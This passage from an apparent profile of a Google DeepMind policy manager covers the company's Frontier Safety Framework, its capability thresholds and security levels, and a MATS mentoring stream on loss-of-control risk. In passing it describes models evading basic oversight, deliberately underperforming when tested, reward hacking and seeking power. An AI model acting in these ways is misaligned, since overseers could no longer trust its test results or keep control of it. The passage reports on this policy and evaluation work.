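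The AI Office's capacity remains a concern. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a slightly higher figure for the AI safety unit, more than 40 of the office's over 140 employees. The Hugging Face incident also showed how much the EU still depends on what companies disclose. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the phase of substantive enforcement"), Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

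## AI policy work at Google DeepMind

Maham is now a Policy Development and Strategy Manager in Google DeepMind's Frontier Policy Development team. The fullest public account of the post is a short profile from MATS, an AI safety research training programme where Maham is a mentor. According to the profile, Maham works where technical AI safety and security meet international governance. The work concerns the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The profile's two examples are biosecurity and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

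The date of the move is not public. Maham was still at SNV in September 2023, when they spoke at the DLD summit, and had joined Google DeepMind by 2026. No paper, talk or post by Maham since the move has been found. The only available evidence of what the job involves is therefore the topics Maham lists and the company's published policy, which does not name Maham.

### The topics in plain terms

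Risk assessment means estimating how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how bad that harm would be. Mitigation means reducing the risk, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests or closing the accounts of people who misuse it.

Both depend on threat modelling, a step-by-step account of who might cause harm and where a model would help them. A biological attack, for example, has several stages, and an analyst asks which of them stop amateurs today. Testers can then check whether the model helps with those stages, which is more informative than testing its general knowledge of biology.

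In external testing, people outside the company look for a model's dangerous abilities or try to break its safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organisations that had tested its models, including Gemini 3. Transparency covers what a developer publishes or tells governments about its models and the results of such tests.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards. Maham's profile does not define "system integrity", but the term usually means that nobody has secretly altered a model or the computers it runs on. MATS's *Systems Security* explains that this matters for safety research because a well-behaved model is of little use if someone can steal its weights or tamper with those computers.

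### How the company defines a dangerous capability

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines these topics in one policy. The company published the first version in May 2024. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the newest listed on its *Frontier Safety* page. Rijo (2026) described the same thresholds in September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

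The main thresholds are critical capability levels. To set one, the company works out the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. There are five:

| Area | What puts a model at the critical level | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
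| Cyber attacks | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | It can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with the same scale of harm | 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

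The framework has a glossary, but it does not define how much harm counts as severe. Another weakness is that a model reaches the threshold for accelerating research only after AI progress has already sped up. Strong protection at that point could come too late, so earlier warnings are very important.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the latter level when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

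### Testing, safeguards and security

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first release outside Google. The central tests, called early warning evaluations, are based on the company's threat models. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing time, so that the results reflect what users could later get it to do. This addresses Maham and Küspert's 2023 warning about abilities that tests miss.

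A later version of the same model gets a full assessment only if the company finds meaningful new capabilities that could undermine its earlier case for release. The company may also skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access.

Because a model could reach a critical level between two assessments, the company sets an alert threshold somewhat below that level. When a model crosses the threshold, staff and, where needed, outside experts estimate how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. That usually means stronger safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but an outsider would need the test results to tell whether the company was correcting the threshold or relaxing its standard.

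For a model at a critical level, the company writes a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept this argument before release. For misuse risks, the requirement applies only when people outside Google get access. For the two research levels, it also covers high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research, because a model with the wrong goals could do damage without being released.

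The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It may include background checks, simulated attacks and dedicated teams for insider threats. Level 3 may add measures that stop anyone from accessing the model weights alone, and level 4 further isolates the weights and strengthens the data centres.

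The company acknowledges that a state might want to steal a model that is very good at cyber attacks. It still recommends only level 2+ for such a model, reasoning that automated defences could limit the damage and that higher security would slow innovation too much. Reasonable people could settle this trade-off differently.

The security levels are also recommendations with exceptions. Google DeepMind can accept weaker protection if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Deployment safeguards have a similar exception, because another release may add little danger if a comparable model is already public with few safeguards. This reasoning holds for each release alone, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

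*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the new version of the framework an improvement, mainly for its tracked levels and higher security standard. It also found the governance section thin and the framework too dependent on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The governance section is indeed a single paragraph, and it does not identify the body that decides whether a risk is acceptable.

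Google publishes some results, including in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report that covers threat models, capability assessments and outside testing for each type of misuse. The report also examines whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. If that is right, the company had not yet reached the acceleration level.

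### Mentoring at MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a non-profit fellowship that trains researchers in AI safety. A typical cohort has around 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round, according to MATS. Fellows work full time on a research project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week.

Maham's stream (MATS's term for a mentor's research group) was probably in the autumn 2026 cohort, though its page gives no date. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists a ten-week programme in Berkeley and London from 28 September to 4 December, after which fellows could apply for 6 to 12 months of further funding. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, fellows received $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing.

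The stream covers policy for "loss-of-control" risks, in which people can no longer direct or stop advanced AI. Maham's two examples in the stream description are recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems that do the same, and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Maham expected to begin with rigorous threat modelling and scenarios. If others had published enough examples of these by the time the programme started, the group could go on to propose best practices for assessing and reducing the risks.

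The 2023 risk map argued only briefly that advanced models might seek power, and it gave no example of one doing so. Threat modelling would have to specify the missing steps, such as which systems a model could reach and which safeguards would have to fail. Critics could then dispute more specific claims, and regulators would know what to test for.

Applicants needed to understand how developers build language models, and ideas such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They did not need a scientific or machine learning background. Maham also asked that they be familiar with the arguments for and against loss of control as a serious risk, and be willing to consider what is feasible. Maham and the fellows would choose projects together, based partly on what policymakers needed.

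No fellows or finished projects from the stream are on public record. MATS's *Policy and Governance* suggests that fellows might produce policy memos, technical specifications, comments on proposed regulations and academic papers. The intended readers include regulators and the governance teams of AI companies.

### Policy work inside a developer

In 2023, Maham and Küspert had rejected self-governance by AI developers. A company may neglect harm to other people, which is a reason to distrust rules it writes for itself. But because it also has better information than outsiders, it is useful to have careful people working there. Maham and Küspert did not object in their brief to anyone working at an AI developer, and Maham's move is not evidence of a change of mind.

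The case for working inside an AI company is strongest where the evidence is internal. To judge whether AI is accelerating its research, Google DeepMind may use data on its own progress as well as tests of its models. An outsider without such data could hardly reach or check the finding in the Argon report. Evidence about incidents can also be internal. The EU, for example, depended on a company's disclosure to learn of the Hugging Face attack.

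A developer's interests can also coincide with the public's. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. A company that pays for strong security therefore has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do the same. Binding rules are one way to achieve that, though Google DeepMind does not call for them in the framework.

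The interests diverge on other questions. A developer gains from rules that cost it little and from rapid adoption of its products, and its policy staff work for an employer with those goals. SNV's funding rules guarded against this kind of conflict. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Larter (2026) discussed how policy develops inside AI companies, international coordination, and the challenge of expanding AI adoption. Owen Larter heads both frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind.

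The concern became more concrete in 2026, when Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind into its global affairs organisation in early September, bringing it closer to the company's lobbying. The team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* ("Google moves its AI risk assessment team out of DeepMind", 2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal worries that the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* added that it might lose access.

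These are fears about what might happen, and none of the three reports describes Google suppressing a finding. The move could help policy staff by bringing them closer to the people who assess the models. But an assessor whose managers also handle government relations may find it harder to report that a product is dangerous. None of the reports mentions Frontier Policy Development, so it is unclear whether the change affected Maham's team.

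The public's benefit from well-informed staff inside a company depends on what those staff can share. Under its framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not mitigated, but the company judges whether those conditions are met. The EU's AI Office can now request information from developers without waiting for that judgement. This power is closer to the legal duties Maham and Küspert called for in 2023.
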